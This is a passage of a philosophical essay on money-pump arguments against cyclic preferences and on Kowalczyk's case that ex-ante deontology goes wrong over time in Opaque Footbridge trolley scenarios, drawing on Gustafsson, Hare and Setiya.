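| Offer | She holds | She can trade it for | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A− | she ends with A− | she gets offer 2 |
| 2 | A | B | she ends with B | she gets offer 3 |
| 3 | A | C | she ends with C | she ends with A |

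The opening offer is strange, because the exploiter is inviting her to hand over money and keep the cup she already has. Yet backward induction tells her to accept:

1. At offer 3, she prefers C to A, so she would take C.
2. At offer 2, refusing therefore means ending with C. She prefers B to C, so she would take B.
3. At offer 1, refusing therefore means ending with B. She prefers A− to B, so she pays.

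She pays the exploiter to go away because she knows that if he stays, she will exchange her one-lump cup (A) for the two-lump cup (B), which she likes less. She would make that exchange because if she refused B she would go on to take C, so by then she would be choosing between B and C.

Rabinowicz came close to this pump in 2001. He described a sequence that offered the agent her starting option plus extra money if she kept going to the end. An agent with cyclic preferences stops at once and never gets the extra money. He concluded that she forgoes a benefit but that nobody exploits her, and he thought real exploitation would need a different kind of sequence. In the Upfront Money Pump, the agent pays a fee at the beginning instead of missing a bonus at the end.

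Gustafsson (2024) thinks philosophers have been slow to notice this result. *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable* restates the pump as a reply to Schick, and cites a book by Sergio Tenenbaum and an essay by Johann Frick as works that have yet to take the result into account.

### The proof by contradiction

A decision problem is *BI-terminating* if, at every choice point, the move that backward induction prescribes ends the sequence. The Upfront Money Pump is BI-terminating because backward induction prescribes that the drinker accept at each of the three offers, and any acceptance ends the sequence. The pump with repeated offers is not, because accepting an offer leads to another one.

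In a BI-terminating problem, the agent doesn't need to trust herself after a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz assume only that at any point she can reach without an irrational move, she chooses rationally and trusts herself to choose rationally at any later point she can reach in the same way. They then argue as follows:

1. Suppose it is rational for her to refuse offer 1.
2. Suppose it is also rational for her to refuse offer 2. She can then reach offer 3 without an irrational move, so she would be rational there and take C. At offer 2 she predicts this, so refusing gives her C and accepting gives her B. She prefers B, so refusing is irrational. This contradicts the supposition in step 2.
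3. So if it is rational to refuse offer 1, she takes B at offer 2.
4. At offer 1 she predicts this, so refusing gives her B and accepting gives her A−. She prefers A−, so refusing is irrational. This contradicts the supposition in step 1.

Refusing to pay is therefore irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that the agent still has a rational move, because paying is clearly rational if she expects to take B otherwise, and nothing prevents her from expecting that.

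The same proof doesn't work for the pump with repeated offers. There, one can show that if refusing the opening trade is rational, she will end with B. To get a contradiction, one must also show that accepting would lead to A−. But accepting leaves two more choices, and she can count on herself to make them rationally only if accepting was rational, which is the point in question. This problem doesn't arise in the Upfront Money Pump, because she has A− as soon as she accepts.

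### A million dollars for a cup of coffee

A small fee may not seem worth worrying about, but Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show how to make it as large as one likes. The exploiter makes a very long list of offers, and accepting any of them ends the sequence:

- A for $1,000,000.02
- B for $1,000,000.01
- C for $1,000,000.00
- A for $999,999.99
- and so on, down to A for $0.03, B for $0.02 and C for $0.01

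If she refuses every offer, she keeps A for free. Each offer costs one cent more than the next and is for a cup she prefers to the one offered next. At the last offer, she would pay one cent for C rather than keep A. Knowing this, she would pay two cents for B at the offer before, and knowing that, three cents for A at the offer before that. The same reasoning applies to every earlier offer, so she accepts the first of the 100,000,002 offers without hearing the rest, and pays over a million dollars for A, the cup she already has.

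This requires her preferences to survive the loss of the money. She must still prefer one lump of sugar to two by more than a cent when either would cost her a million dollars. Many cyclic preferences won't be that robust, but the smaller pump works even if they aren't. Gustafsson agrees with Schick that any payment for something the agent could have kept for free is enough, since the exploitation indicates irrationality whatever the amount.

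### Was the free cup ever available?

Howard Sobel, Teddy Seidenfeld and Lara Buchak object that the drinker could not have kept A. To keep it, she would have to refuse all three offers. She can refuse offer 1, but she can't make her later self refuse B and C, and she correctly predicts that her later self will accept. If A was never within her power, she didn't pay for something she could have had for free. She chose the best result she could secure.

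Gustafsson, following Katie Steele, accepts that paying at offer 1 is rational given the agent's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves. She can't secure A because she would take C over A and B over C, which are both part of her preference cycle. Someone with acyclic preferences who ranked A first could refuse the same three offers and keep the cup. The agent could reasonably blame a waiter who was going to swap her cup by force, but here nobody stops her from refusing.

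The dispute is partly about when a plan counts as available. Gustafsson counts a plan as available if the agent can follow it intentionally, forming the intention to carry it out as she goes. By that standard, refusing three times is available even if she predicts that she won't do it. On a stricter standard, a plan is available only if she can now guarantee that it will happen, so refusing three times is not. The stricter standard seems to excuse too much, because any predictable failure by an agent's later self would then count as a fact about her circumstances.

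Steele and Gustafsson's answer still needs a step from "these preferences cause a loss here" to "these preferences are irrational". For this step, Gustafsson uses the principle that if a combination of preferences would force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in even one possible situation, it is irrational in every situation. He reasons that a person's rationality shouldn't depend on luck, such as never having met an exploiter. On this principle, an agent can't defend her preferences by pointing out that nobody will ever make her these three offers.

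Rabinowicz doubts that exploitability settles the matter, and thinks we should also ask whether an attitude is well grounded. He draws a comparison with beliefs. Suppose someone has good reason to expect that brainwashing will leave her far too skeptical about some claim tomorrow. She sensibly refuses to adopt tomorrow's low confidence today. Bas van Fraassen has shown that a bookmaker can then offer her a series of bets, each attractive to her at the time, that together guarantee a loss. She is exploitable because of the brainwashing she expects, even though her present belief is perfectly reasonable. If preferences with several dimensions can be cyclic for good reasons, Rabinowicz says, their exploitability may not be enough to condemn them.

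The drinker, though, expects no brainwashing. Gustafsson makes a related point against Brian Hedden, who defends money-pumped agents by comparing them to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two rational people each do what is best for themselves, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The players fail because they want different things. The drinker has the same preferences at offer 3 as at offer 1 and still knows everything she knew then, so one would expect her to do better than two rivals.

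This reply is less effective when an agent's verdicts change over time. The ferry captain who won't adopt a plan with more than a 1% risk rules out the second trip on Monday and permits it on Tuesday. Her rule stays the same, but on Monday she predicts that she will judge the trip differently the next day.

### Ahmed's self-regulation

Arif Ahmed proposes *self-regulation*, a way of choosing that protects an agent with cyclic preferences from the Upfront Money Pump. The agent asks which results she would accept if she could choose directly among the results of all the plans open to her. She then avoids, whenever she can, any move that might lead by permitted steps to a result she would not accept in that choice. Under the Uncovered-Choice Rule, the drinker would accept A, B or C in a direct choice but not A−. So she refuses to pay at offer 1, and whatever she does afterward, she ends with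 a cup she hasn't paid for.

Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction still applies to her. If refusing to pay is rational, she will rationally take B at offer 2, and she prefers A− to B. Her preferences and predictions therefore give her reason to pay, even though her method requires her to refuse.

Ahmed replies that even if this shows she is irrational, she has kept her money. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because his question is whether cyclic preferences are rational. Keeping the money matters more to an agent who wants protection. Self-regulation can protect her from this particular exploiter, even though it can't prove that her preferences are rational.

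John Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump is an attempt to catch self-regulators. The agent first picks one of three pairs: A− or B, B− or C, C− or A. In each pair she prefers the cup with the fee, which she could have had without the fee by picking another pair, so she pays an avoidable fee whichever pair she picks. But if she starts with A, she may end with C−, which she prefers to A, and the exploiter may have to give away a cup he would rather have kept, so this isn't a money pump by Gustafsson's narrower definition.

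He therefore adds a lottery. Suppose a die decides which cup the drinker gets, and write A−− for A with two small fees deducted. Her preference for each cup over the next in the circle is strong enough to survive both fees, so she prefers A−− to B, B−− to C, and C−− to A. There are three gambles:

| Die shows | G | G− | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | A | A− | C−− |
| 3 or 4 | B | B− | A−− |
| 5 or 6 | C | C− | B−− |

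G, G− and H all give her an equal chance of each kind of cup. G is free, G− costs one fee and H costs two, so before the roll she prefers G to G−, and G− to H. Gustafsson derives this ranking from the principle that if two gambles offer matching results with the same probabilities, except that one gamble's results are all soured, the agent prefers the other.

She starts with G. Before the roll, the exploiter offers her G− in exchange. If she accepts, there are no more offers. If she refuses, he rolls the die, gives her the cup that G assigns her, and offers to swap it for the one in column H. She always accepts this swap, because she prefers C−− to A, A−− to B, and B−− to C. Refusing the opening offer therefore amounts to choosing H, so she accepts G− and pays one fee to keep what she already had.

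Self-regulation doesn't help her here. It requires her to avoid results she would have rejected in a direct choice, but only if she can. She would have rejected both G− and H, because she prefers G to either. But she can't get G without refusing a swap she will want to make.

The table also shows that cyclic preferences can produce a conflict even without an exploiter. Whatever the die shows, she prefers the cup in column H to the cup in column G. Yet before the roll, she prefers G to H, because H gives her the same chances minus two fees. An agent with an ordinary ranking never faces this conflict.

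### One pump for every kind of chooser

The Upfront Money Pump fails against people who don't look ahead properly. A myopic drinker compares A− with A and refuses to pay. She compares B with A and refuses again, then takes C and pays nothing. A naive drinker never plans to end with A−, so she also refuses to pay. The Standard Money Pump fails against people who do look ahead properly, so an exploiter who used either pump would have to know how his victim makes decisions.

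Gustafsson's *A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated*, published in *Mind*, concerns the three kinds of agent named in its title. According to a footnote in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, minimally sophisticated agents predict their later choices as sophisticated agents do, but needn't predict that they would choose rationally after an irrational move. The proof by contradiction assumes exactly this limited trust in their own later rationality.

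The pump with the die already works against all three:

- The myopic drinker compares G− with G and refuses. After the roll, she makes the swap and ends with H, having paid two fees.
- The naive drinker may plan to keep her cup after the roll, and refuses G− for that reason. When the time comes she has only two cups to choose between, and she takes the one she prefers. She also pays two fees.
- The minimally sophisticated drinker predicts the swap and pays one fee. The problem is BI-terminating, so she doesn't need to trust herself after a mistake.

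This pump therefore assumes very little foresight. The drinker has to look only one choice ahead and predict that, when she holds one cup and is offered another, she will take the one she prefers. If she can't predict that, she loses more. Whatever she does at the opening offer, she can avoid paying only by later refusing a cup she prefers to the one she holds.

### When foresight makes things worse

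Foresight halves the drinker's loss in the die pump, but it can make the loss much larger for people with *present bias*, who give extra weight to whatever they can have immediately. Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors found that a sophisticated agent with this bias can end up with an exponentially small share of the best available reward.

Suppose Lena has an account containing $1 that grows by 90% a day, and she can close it on any day up to the tenth, when it will hold $613. She values any money she has to wait for at half its amount. On day 9 she could take $323 at once or wait for $613, which is worth $307 to her, so she would take the $323. On day 8 she could take $170 or wait for the $323 she now expects, which is worth $161 to her, so she would take the $170. By the same reasoning, she would close the account on any earlier day. On day 0 she chooses between $1 now and $1.90 tomorrow,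 which is worth 95 cents to her, so she closes the account and leaves with $1.

If Lena were naive, she would plan to wait for the $613 but give in on day 9 and take $323. Her foresight costs her $322. Each extra day of growth would nearly double the best reward without changing what she takes, so her share of it shrinks exponentially.

Lena hasn't fallen into a money pump, because she doesn't pay for anything she could have kept for free. She misses a better course for the same reason that the drinker pays upfront. Each predicts that her later self will choose something she doesn't now want, and takes the best result she can get before that happens.

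### Pumps without a cycle

The drinker's trouble began with cyclic preferences, but an agent whose preferences are orderly at every moment can be in a similar position. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue this in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* for people who care whether their evidence is ambiguous. They again assume only that the agent trusts her rationality after making rational choices.

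The argument uses two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the agent, Vera, knows nothing about the mix in the second. Someone will draw one ball from each. Vera would rather bet $100 on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and she has the same preference for black. Many people share these preferences, which the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous.

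Suppose Vera will learn whether the two balls have the same color. Elga and Gustafsson assume that once she has learned something, she compares bets only by what they pay in the cases that remain possible. If the colors match, a bet on known red and a bet on unknown red win in exactly the same cases, so she no longer cares which she has. If the colors differ, there are two possibilities:

- She likes unknown red at least as much as known red. Then she prefers known red now, although she knows that whatever she learns, she will like unknown red at least as much.
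- She prefers known red. When the colors differ, known red wins exactly when unknown black does, and unknown red wins exactly when known black does. So she also prefers unknown black to known black. But at the moment she prefers known black, and if the colors match she won't care. Whatever she learns, then, she will like unknown black at least as much.

In both cases she now has a preference that she knows will disappear or reverse, whatever she learns. Elga and Gustafsson call this an anticipated preference reversal and argue that anyone who has one is open to a money pump.

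The upfront method suggests how such a pump could work. In the first possibility, suppose Vera holds a ticket for known red. An exploiter offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses, he will tell her whether the colors match and then offer her a ticket for unknown red, plus a cent, in exchange for hers. She knows that she will make this trade whatever he tells her. If the fee is small enough, she prefers paying it and keeping known red to ending up with unknown red and a cent, so she pays to keep a ticket she already had.

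## Does foresight protect an agent whose constraint depends on what it knows?

If a deontic constraint depends on what the agent knows about the people at risk, one more piece of information can predictably change what it permits, just as it can change Vera's preference between tickets. Kowalczyk asks whether foresight can protect an agent with such a constraint from money pumps.

### Three people in three suitcases

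In his Opaque Footbridge case, three people, A, B and C, are each inside a suitcase. Two of the suitcases lie on a track in the path of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is in which. The agent, whom we can call Iris, can push a lever that drops the footbridge suitcase onto the track. This will stop the trolley, killing the person in that suitcase but saving the other two. Transparent Footbridge is the same except that everyone knows who is where.

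Suppose surviving unharmed is worth 100 to each person, surviving with a mild trauma 99, and dying 0. (These figures are illustrations and don't come from Kowalczyk.) In the opaque case, two people will die if Iris does nothing, so each of the three has a 1/3 chance of surviving, worth 33.3. If she pushes, only one will die, so each has a 2/3 chance, worth 66.7. Pushing is therefore in everyone's interest. In the transparent case, if A is on the footbridge, pushing gives A 0 and the others 100 each, while doing nothing gives A 100 and the others 0. Pushing still saves more people, but it isn't in A's interest.

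These figures give every death the same value, although the person on the footbridge would die by being used to stop the train and the people on the track would die by accident. Kowalczyk thinks this makes little difference to how bad the death is for the victim, but the philosopher Judith Thomson argued, in a similar case, that it is worse to die because someone grabbed you and took your organs than to die of organ failure. Even if Thomson is right, pushing stays in everyone's interest unless being killed to stop the train is worth −100 or less, which would make it at least as much worse than an ordinary death as an ordinary death is worse than surviving.

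Ex-ante deontology combines constraints on harming people with Ex-Ante Pareto, which requires an agent to choose the option whose prospect is best for everyone, if there is one. On this view, harming someone is normally wrong, but not when it improves everyone's prospects given the information available at the time. So Iris must push in the opaque case and must not push in the transparent one.

Kowalczyk finds a rationale for ex-ante deontology in Nozick, who wrote that the person sacrificed for others "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". If that is why Iris may not push A off the footbridge, it is no reason against pushing in the opaque case, where pushing raises each person's chance of living from 1/3 to 2/3. Two simpler views treat the cases alike. *Permissivism* has no deontic constraints, so it implies that Iris should push in both. *Ex-post deontology* keeps its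 constraint even when breaking it would improve everyone's prospects, so it implies that she should not push in either. Ex-ante deontology is an attractive compromise because it protects people like A but still allows Iris to push when that improves everyone's prospects.

### Case One: starting and then stopping

A problem arises when Iris learns partway through who is in which suitcase. In Case One it is 12:00, and everyone will peek out of their suitcases by 13:00. The trolley will pass under the footbridge at 13:15. The lever is rusty, so it will drop the suitcase only if Iris starts pushing now and keeps pushing until the trolley arrives. If she stops at 13:00, the person on the footbridge will see her and be mildly traumatized to realize how close they came to dying. She can also walk away at 12:00 and let the trolley continue.

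| Course | Who dies | Each person's chances at 12:00 | Value to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk away | The two on the track | 1/3 survival | 33.3 |
| Start pushing, stop at 13:00 | The two on the track | 1/3 survival with trauma | 33 |
| Push until the trolley arrives | The person on the footbridge | 2/3 survival | 66.7 |

At 12:00, pushing until the trolley arrives gives everyone the best prospect, so Iris starts pushing. At 13:00 she sees that A, say, is on the footbridge. Continuing would now give A 0 and the others 100 each, while stopping would give A 99 and the others 0. Continuing is no longer in everyone's interest, so the constraint applies again and she stops. She would also have stopped if she had seen B or C.

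Only the information has changed between 12:00 and 13:00. A was on the footbridge all along, and the trolley was always going to hit the other two. The new information was bound to change the verdict because one of the three had to be on the footbridge.

Kowalczyk objects that Iris predictably abandons her own plan, which seems irrational, and that she leaves someone traumatized for nothing, which seems immoral. On the second point, Kowalczyk argues that Iris violates Sequential Pareto, because whoever is on the footbridge, starting and then stopping has the same result as walking away, except that this person is worse off.

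He thinks deontologists should accept the principle here because the two courses of action are alike in every way that matters to them. In both, the trolley kills the same two people and nobody is used to stop it.

Starting and then stopping also gives everyone a worse prospect than walking away. At 12:00, before anyone looks out, it is worth 33 to each person, while walking away is worth 33.3. Kowalczyk points out that Iris therefore also violates a sequential version of Ex-Ante Pareto, which forbids following a course that gives everyone a worse prospect than another available course.

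This second kind of violation isn't limited to views with constraints. Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto*, finds it in a theory that gives extra weight to benefits for people with worse expectations. Suppose a planner takes the square root of each person's expected benefit and adds up the results. She can give two people 40 each, or flip a coin that gives one of them 100 and the other nothing. The coin gives each an expectation of 50, so she prefers it, with a total of 14.1 against 12.6. Once it has landed, the outcome of 100 and 0 totals 10, while a last-minute option of 39 each totals 12.5. She switches, and both people get 39 when they could have had 40. Her concern for the worse off, like Iris's constraint, takes effect only when she learns who they are.

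### What foresight does in Case One

If Iris uses sophisticated choice, she predicts at 12:00 that she will stop at 13:00 whoever is on the footbridge. Starting to push therefore gives each person 33, and walking away gives each 33.3. Nobody serves as a train stop either way. She therefore walks away, so nobody is traumatized and she doesn't violate Sequential Pareto.

But pushing until the trolley arrived would have been worth 66.7 to each person. Foresight saves each person 0.3 but leaves each 33.3 short of the best course. In the terms used for the coffee drinker, Iris no longer gives something up for nothing, but she still misses a better course.

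She doesn't violate Sequential Pareto here. The person on the footbridge lives if she walks away and dies if she pushes through, so the better prospect at 12:00 doesn't lead to an ending that is better for everyone. A deontologist can defend the shortfall as Mac defends his refusal to kill Jack, by saying that one must accept it to avoid killing someone against his interest.

Iris isn't quite in Mac's position, because Mac never wanted to kill Jack, whereas Iris's view at 12:00 favors pushing through. She walks away only because she doesn't expect to carry it out. If the lever had a lock to keep it moving once she started, she would use it and double everyone's chance of surviving. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*, a blog post retelling Kowalczyk's paper, raises this as a separate objection, since it seems strange for a moral view to recommend committing now to something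 it will later forbid.

She would even use a lock whose noise left each survivor mildly traumatized. Using it would give each person a 2/3 chance of 99, which is worth 66, while walking away would still be worth only 33.3. Pushing early in Kowalczyk's second case is like using this lock.

### Case Two: pushing too early

In Case Two the lever is well oiled, so Iris can drop the suitcase at any moment. She can't leave before 13:00, and everyone will again peek out by then. She can push at 12:00, or wait until 13:00 and decide just before she leaves. If she pushes at 12:00, the two survivors will hear the person she dropped scream for an extra hour, which will mildly traumatize them. Pushing at 13:00 would spare them this.

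For each person, pushing at 12:00 is worth 66, waiting and then pushing is worth 66.7, and never pushing is worth 33.3. So at 12:00 the best course for everyone is to wait and then push.

Iris works backward. At 13:00 she will see someone on the footbridge and refuse to push, because pushing will be against that person's interest. Waiting therefore means never pushing. Her choice at 12:00 is between 66 and 33.3 for each person, so she pushes immediately.

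Her decision violates Sequential Pareto, as a comparison of the endings shows:

| On the footbridge | If she pushes at 12:00 | If she waits and pushes at 13:00 |
|---|---|---|
| A | A 0, B 99, C 99 | A 0, B 100, C 100 |
| B | A 99, B 0, C 99 | A 100, B 0, C 100 |
| C | A 99, B 99, C 0 | A 100, B 100, C 0 |

In each row, Iris kills the same person by the same means and saves the same two. The only difference is that the survivors are worse off if she pushes early. Pushing early doesn't help the victim either, because the trolley still arrives at 13:15 and the victim just waits longer on the track.

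A naive Iris, who lacks foresight, would plan to wait and then push, but after waiting she would refuse to push at 13:00. The two people on the track would die and the person on the footbridge would live. This ending isn't a soured version of any other, so she would comply with Sequential Pareto. Yet at 12:00 her course of action would be worth only half as much to each person as pushing at once.

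| Case | Without foresight | With foresight | Best prospect for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case One | Start and stop: 33 | Walk away: 33.3 | Push until the trolley arrives: 66.7 |
| Case Two | Wait, then refuse: 33.3 | Push at 12:00: 66 | Wait and push: 66.7 |

Foresight improves everyone's prospects in both cases, but it doesn't lead to the best course in either. In Case One it prevents a pointless trauma but leaves a large loss. In Case Two it prevents most of a large loss by inflicting a pointless trauma. Sequential Pareto doesn't settle which is worse, because it detects only waste and not how badly people fare overall.

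The waste in Case Two could also be much greater than an hour of distress. With these values, Iris pushes at 12:00 as long as surviving an early push is worth more than 50. Suppose the extra hour did such lasting damage that survival was worth only 51. Pushing at 12:00 would then be worth 34 to each person, slightly more than the 33.3 from never pushing, so she would still do it. Each survivor would lose almost half of what survival is worth without that damage, although Iris could have saved both of them unharmed by pushing an hour later.

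### Paying not to know

Kowalczyk's second complaint about Case Two is that Iris would rather traumatize two people than get free information. At 12:00, she is in effect choosing whether to push now or to find out first who is in which suitcase, and she could still push after finding out.

For an agent who wants the best prospects for everyone, free information can't make things worse. I. J. Good published the classic paper on the value of free evidence in 1967. A permissivist can wait, get the information, and push anyway, which is worth 66.7, compared with 66 for pushing now. For Iris, waiting is worth only 33.3, because she won't push once she has the information.

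Kowalczyk accepts that avoiding information can be rational when learning is risky, for example because new evidence might make real dangers look unlikely. Case Two doesn't involve that risk, because Iris would learn exactly who is on the footbridge without being misled about anything.

A defender might compare Iris to a man who talks in his sleep and so asks his friends not to tell him their secrets. But he regards talking in his sleep as a failing, whereas Iris believes that refusing to push at 13:00 would be right. She avoids the information because it would lead her to do what her own view would then require. The comparison fits only if she regards her constraint as a weakness.

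Another possible defense is that an agent should judge people's prospects by the best information available. Everyone will soon know who is where, so prospects based on ignorance would give Iris no good reason to push at 12:00. Kowalczyk replies that it matters that the information isn't available yet. He also offers a version in which the information arguably doesn't exist at 12:00. Iris can either commit at 12:00 to pushing at 13:00 or leave the decision open, and in the meantime an indeterministic mechanism will reshuffle the suitcases. Nobody can fault her at 12:00 for ignoring who will be where, because chance hasn't settled it yet.

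*The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* takes information avoidance further. Suppose Iris will see who is in the suitcase just before she can push, unless she blinds herself first. Ex-ante deontology then seems to give her a very strong reason to blind herself. A defender can reply that morality doesn't require such sacrifices for strangers, but that reply doesn't help if she could wear a blindfold instead.

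The post also describes an agent who knows which six people are in danger but not which of them is standing on the bridge. Pushing with her eyes shut improves everyone's prospects, but pushing after she has looked does not. The post assumes that closing one's eyes can't make a killing permissible. An ex-ante deontologist who accepts the verdict on Opaque Footbridge could reply that this is the same case without the suitcases, at least if the six people don't know where they are either. It would be harder for her to explain why the agent may keep her eyes shut when she could easily open them.

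### Could she have waited and pushed?

Sequential Pareto compares a course only with other courses available to the agent, so the objection that the drinker could never have kept her free cup has a counterpart here. If Iris is conscientious, she won't push at 13:00, so she can't "wait and push". She can only push now or never, and pushing now is better for everyone. Kowalczyk's reply is also similar to the one in the drinker's case, that waiting and pushing is available because no external obstacle blocks it. The lever works at 13:00, and the survivors endure the extra hour only because Iris will be unwilling to do then what she is willing to do at 12:00.

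A deontologist can put the objection better by saying that pushing at 13:00 isn't a real alternative because it is forbidden. Nora could have got $3,500 for her boat by inventing a rival bid, but nobody would say she wasted $300 by accepting $3,200. If we likewise remove the push from Iris's options, she picks the best course that remains.

But Nora's honesty benefits the buyer, who doesn't have to deal with a liar. Deleting the later push doesn't benefit the person on the footbridge, whom Iris kills anyway. When Mac pays a contractor to kill Jack, he can at least say that he didn't do the killing himself, but Iris does the killing whether she pushes early or late.

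She can reply that at 13:00, unlike on the other course, she would know whom she was killing. Perhaps killing a known person against his interest wrongs him in a way that killing an unknown person to improve everyone's prospects does not. If so, the two courses don't end alike, and Sequential Pareto doesn't apply.

This is a consistent position, but it is odd for Iris to put this concern ahead of the survivors. If they asked her why they had to listen to the screaming for an extra hour, she would have to say it was so she wouldn't know who was screaming. Her ignorance doesn't benefit her victim. The position also doesn't answer the complaint about information avoidance, because it only names her reason for avoiding the information.

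Whether ignorance can matter this much is a question on which two other compromise views differ.

### Hare's and Setiya's compromises

Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, argues that one should do what is expectedly best for everybody, and that theories with constraints go wrong when they forbid it. On his view, Iris must push in the opaque case, but in the transparent case she may push or not. Kowalczyk reports the explanation that when she knows more about the people and their lives, her reasons for pushing and for not pushing become incommensurable, meaning that neither set is stronger and they aren't equally strong. She needs some way to break the deadlock, and a policy of not intervening will do.

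In *Ignorance, Beneficence, and Rights*, Setiya (2020) argues that ignorance of who will die matters to the ethics of killing, because some of the reasons involved depend on personal acquaintance. He thinks that Iris must not push in the transparent case, and that if she had to push in the opaque case, she would have to push in the transparent case too. He concludes that in the opaque case she may push or not. According to Kowalczyk, Setiya locates the incommensurability between a person's interest in surviving and the value of his autonomy.

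| View | Opaque Footbridge | Transparent Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante deontology | Must push | Must not push |
| Hare | Must push | May do either |
| Setiya | May do either | Must not push |

Kowalczyk doubts that either view will satisfy deontologists. On Hare's view, a constraint is at best a way to break deadlocks, which is much weaker than a prohibition. Kowalczyk also agrees with Setiya's objection that the transparent case would be no different if the three people were perfect duplicates, or strangers about whom Iris knew nothing. Against Setiya's own view, Kowalczyk says that the opaque case would be no different if the three were children too young to have autonomy, or Iris's friends and family.

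Views that depend on acquaintance also need a standard for how much acquaintance is enough. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* borrows a case from Hare in which the suitcase on the footbridge has a crack, and the occupant's red, sweating ear is sticking out. The post asks whether seeing an ear is enough to make pushing wrong and, if not, whether seeing half a face would be. It argues that ex-ante deontology has no principled answer.

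Ex-ante deontology, as Kowalczyk defines it, has an answer because what matters is each person's prospects, not how well Iris knows anyone. Suppose the ear suggests that A is on the footbridge with probability p. Then A dies with probability p if Iris pushes and 1 − p if she doesn't. Pushing is therefore in A's interest as long as p is below 1/2, and it is in the interest of B and C anyway. So seeing an ear that could belong to anyone changes nothing, but the constraint returns if the ear is probably A's. The threshold is sharp, since Iris must push at 49% and must not push at 51%, but it isn't arbitrary. It does give her a reason to look away before the evidence reaches 50%. The question is harder for Setiya, who can't answer it by calculating a probability if acquaintance with the person is what matters.

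### How the compromises fare over time

In Case One, Hare's view requires Iris to start pushing at 12:00 and permits her to stop at 13:00. If she stops, she has traumatized someone for nothing, but she may also keep pushing, which is the best course for everyone. Ex-ante deontology forces her to start and then stop unless she has foresight. Kowalczyk admits this difference and compares it to the one between money pumps that force an agent to lose and those that merely allow it, but he thinks it is bad enough that Hare's view permits the waste.

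Foresight gives a follower of Hare only limited help, because she may not know what she will do when both options are permissible. Suppose she will push at 13:00 with probability q, whoever she sees on the footbridge. In Case Two, waiting is then worth 33.3 + 33.3q to each person. Kowalczyk considers an agent who would toss a fair coin. If she waits, everyone has an even chance of survival, worth 50, so she pushes at 12:00, which is worth 66. Pushing at 12:00 is better for everyone unless q is more than 0.98.

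A policy of not intervening makes q equal to 0, so a follower of Hare who adopts it will push at 12:00 and violate Sequential Pareto, just as an ex-ante deontologist would. She can safely wait only if she is almost certain to push at 13:00. But then she would nearly always kill the person on the footbridge in such cases, so her freedom not to push would be of little use to anyone who wanted to keep a constraint.

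A small q doesn't prevent waste in Case One either. Starting to push is worth about 33 + 33.7q to each person and walking away is worth 33.3, so starting is better for everyone if q is more than about 0.01. A follower of Hare with a 10% chance of carrying on should therefore start, although nine times out of ten she will stop and leave someone traumatized for no benefit. This looks less objectionable than what an ex-ante deontologist without foresight does, since the people in the suitcases get a real chance in return, but Sequential Pareto still rules out the likely outcome.

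Hare anticipates the charge of information avoidance. He says that because greater knowledge brings greater incommensurability, a better-informed later self needn't be a good adviser to an earlier self who still faces a clear choice. Kowalczyk replies that this may explain why Iris shouldn't defer to the person she will be at 13:00, but not why she should take steps to avoid becoming that person.

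Setiya's view permits Iris to start pushing in Case One and then requires her to stop. Foresight solves this problem, as it does for ex-ante deontology. If she knows she will stop, starting can only traumatize someone, so she has no reason to start. Case Two is harder because she must not push at 13:00, so waiting means never pushing. Her choice at 12:00 is therefore almost the same as in Opaque Footbridge, with a mild trauma added for the survivors, and Kowalczyk infers that she may still push. If she does, she violates Sequential Pareto and avoids free information.

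She may also wait, which gives her a defense that an ex-ante deontologist lacks. If she adds Sequential Pareto to her principles, she can't push at 12:00, because waiting and then pushing would be better for two people and worse for nobody. She can't push at 13:00 either, because the constraint forbids it. So she never pushes, and each person's prospect at 12:00 falls from 66 to 33.3. An ex-ante deontologist can't accept that loss, because Ex-Ante Pareto requires her to push at 12:00 when she knows that she won't push later. A follower of Setiya can accept it, but in Case Two she will then act just as an ex-post deontologist would.

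## Does an unconditional constraint avoid the problem?

A deontologist can avoid Iris's trouble by never lifting the constraint. Suppose Tomas accepts ex-post deontology, so he won't drop anyone onto the track even when doing so would improve everyone's prospects. In Case One he walks away at 12:00. In Case Two he waits and never pushes, so finding out who is in which suitcase makes no difference to him. He leaves each person with a 1/3 chance of survival when they could have had 2/3, but he doesn't abandon a plan or traumatize anyone for nothing.

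Kowalczyk argues that Tomas can still be led to cause a needless injury. The argument combines Tomas's constraint with One-Person Ex-Ante Pareto, a principle that most deontologists would find hard to give up. Under this principle, when a choice affects exactly one person, one should choose the option whose prospect is best for that person, if there is such an option. This is weaker than the Ex-Ante Pareto principle that Iris follows, because it doesn't apply when a choice affects two or more people.

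### Three buttons

In Two Opaque Tracks, a runaway trolley on each of two parallel tracks is heading for two suitcases, and a third suitcase sits on a footbridge above each track. A, B and C are in the first track's suitcases, but nobody knows who is in which one. The second track's suitcases contain only sand.

Tomas has three buttons. Button a moves A from his suitcase to the matching suitcase at the second track, so if A was on the first footbridge, he ends up on the second. Buttons b and c do the same for B and C. Pressing any button also topples the suitcase on the second footbridge, which stops the second trolley whatever it contains.

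Suppose Tomas presses only button a. There is a 2/3 chance that A was on the first track, in which case he is now on the second track, where the falling suitcase saves him. There is a 1/3 chance that he was on the footbridge, in which case he is now inside the suitcase that falls. The button therefore cuts A's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3. B and C stay where they were, each with a 2/3 risk.

If Tomas presses all three buttons, whoever was on the footbridge dies and the other two live, just as if he had pushed the lever in Opaque Footbridge. Hare, who devised a similar case, argues that Tomas should press each button whatever he does later, and so should press all three. On this view, a choice about a group can consist of choices about individuals, and it is fine to act in each individual's expected interests.

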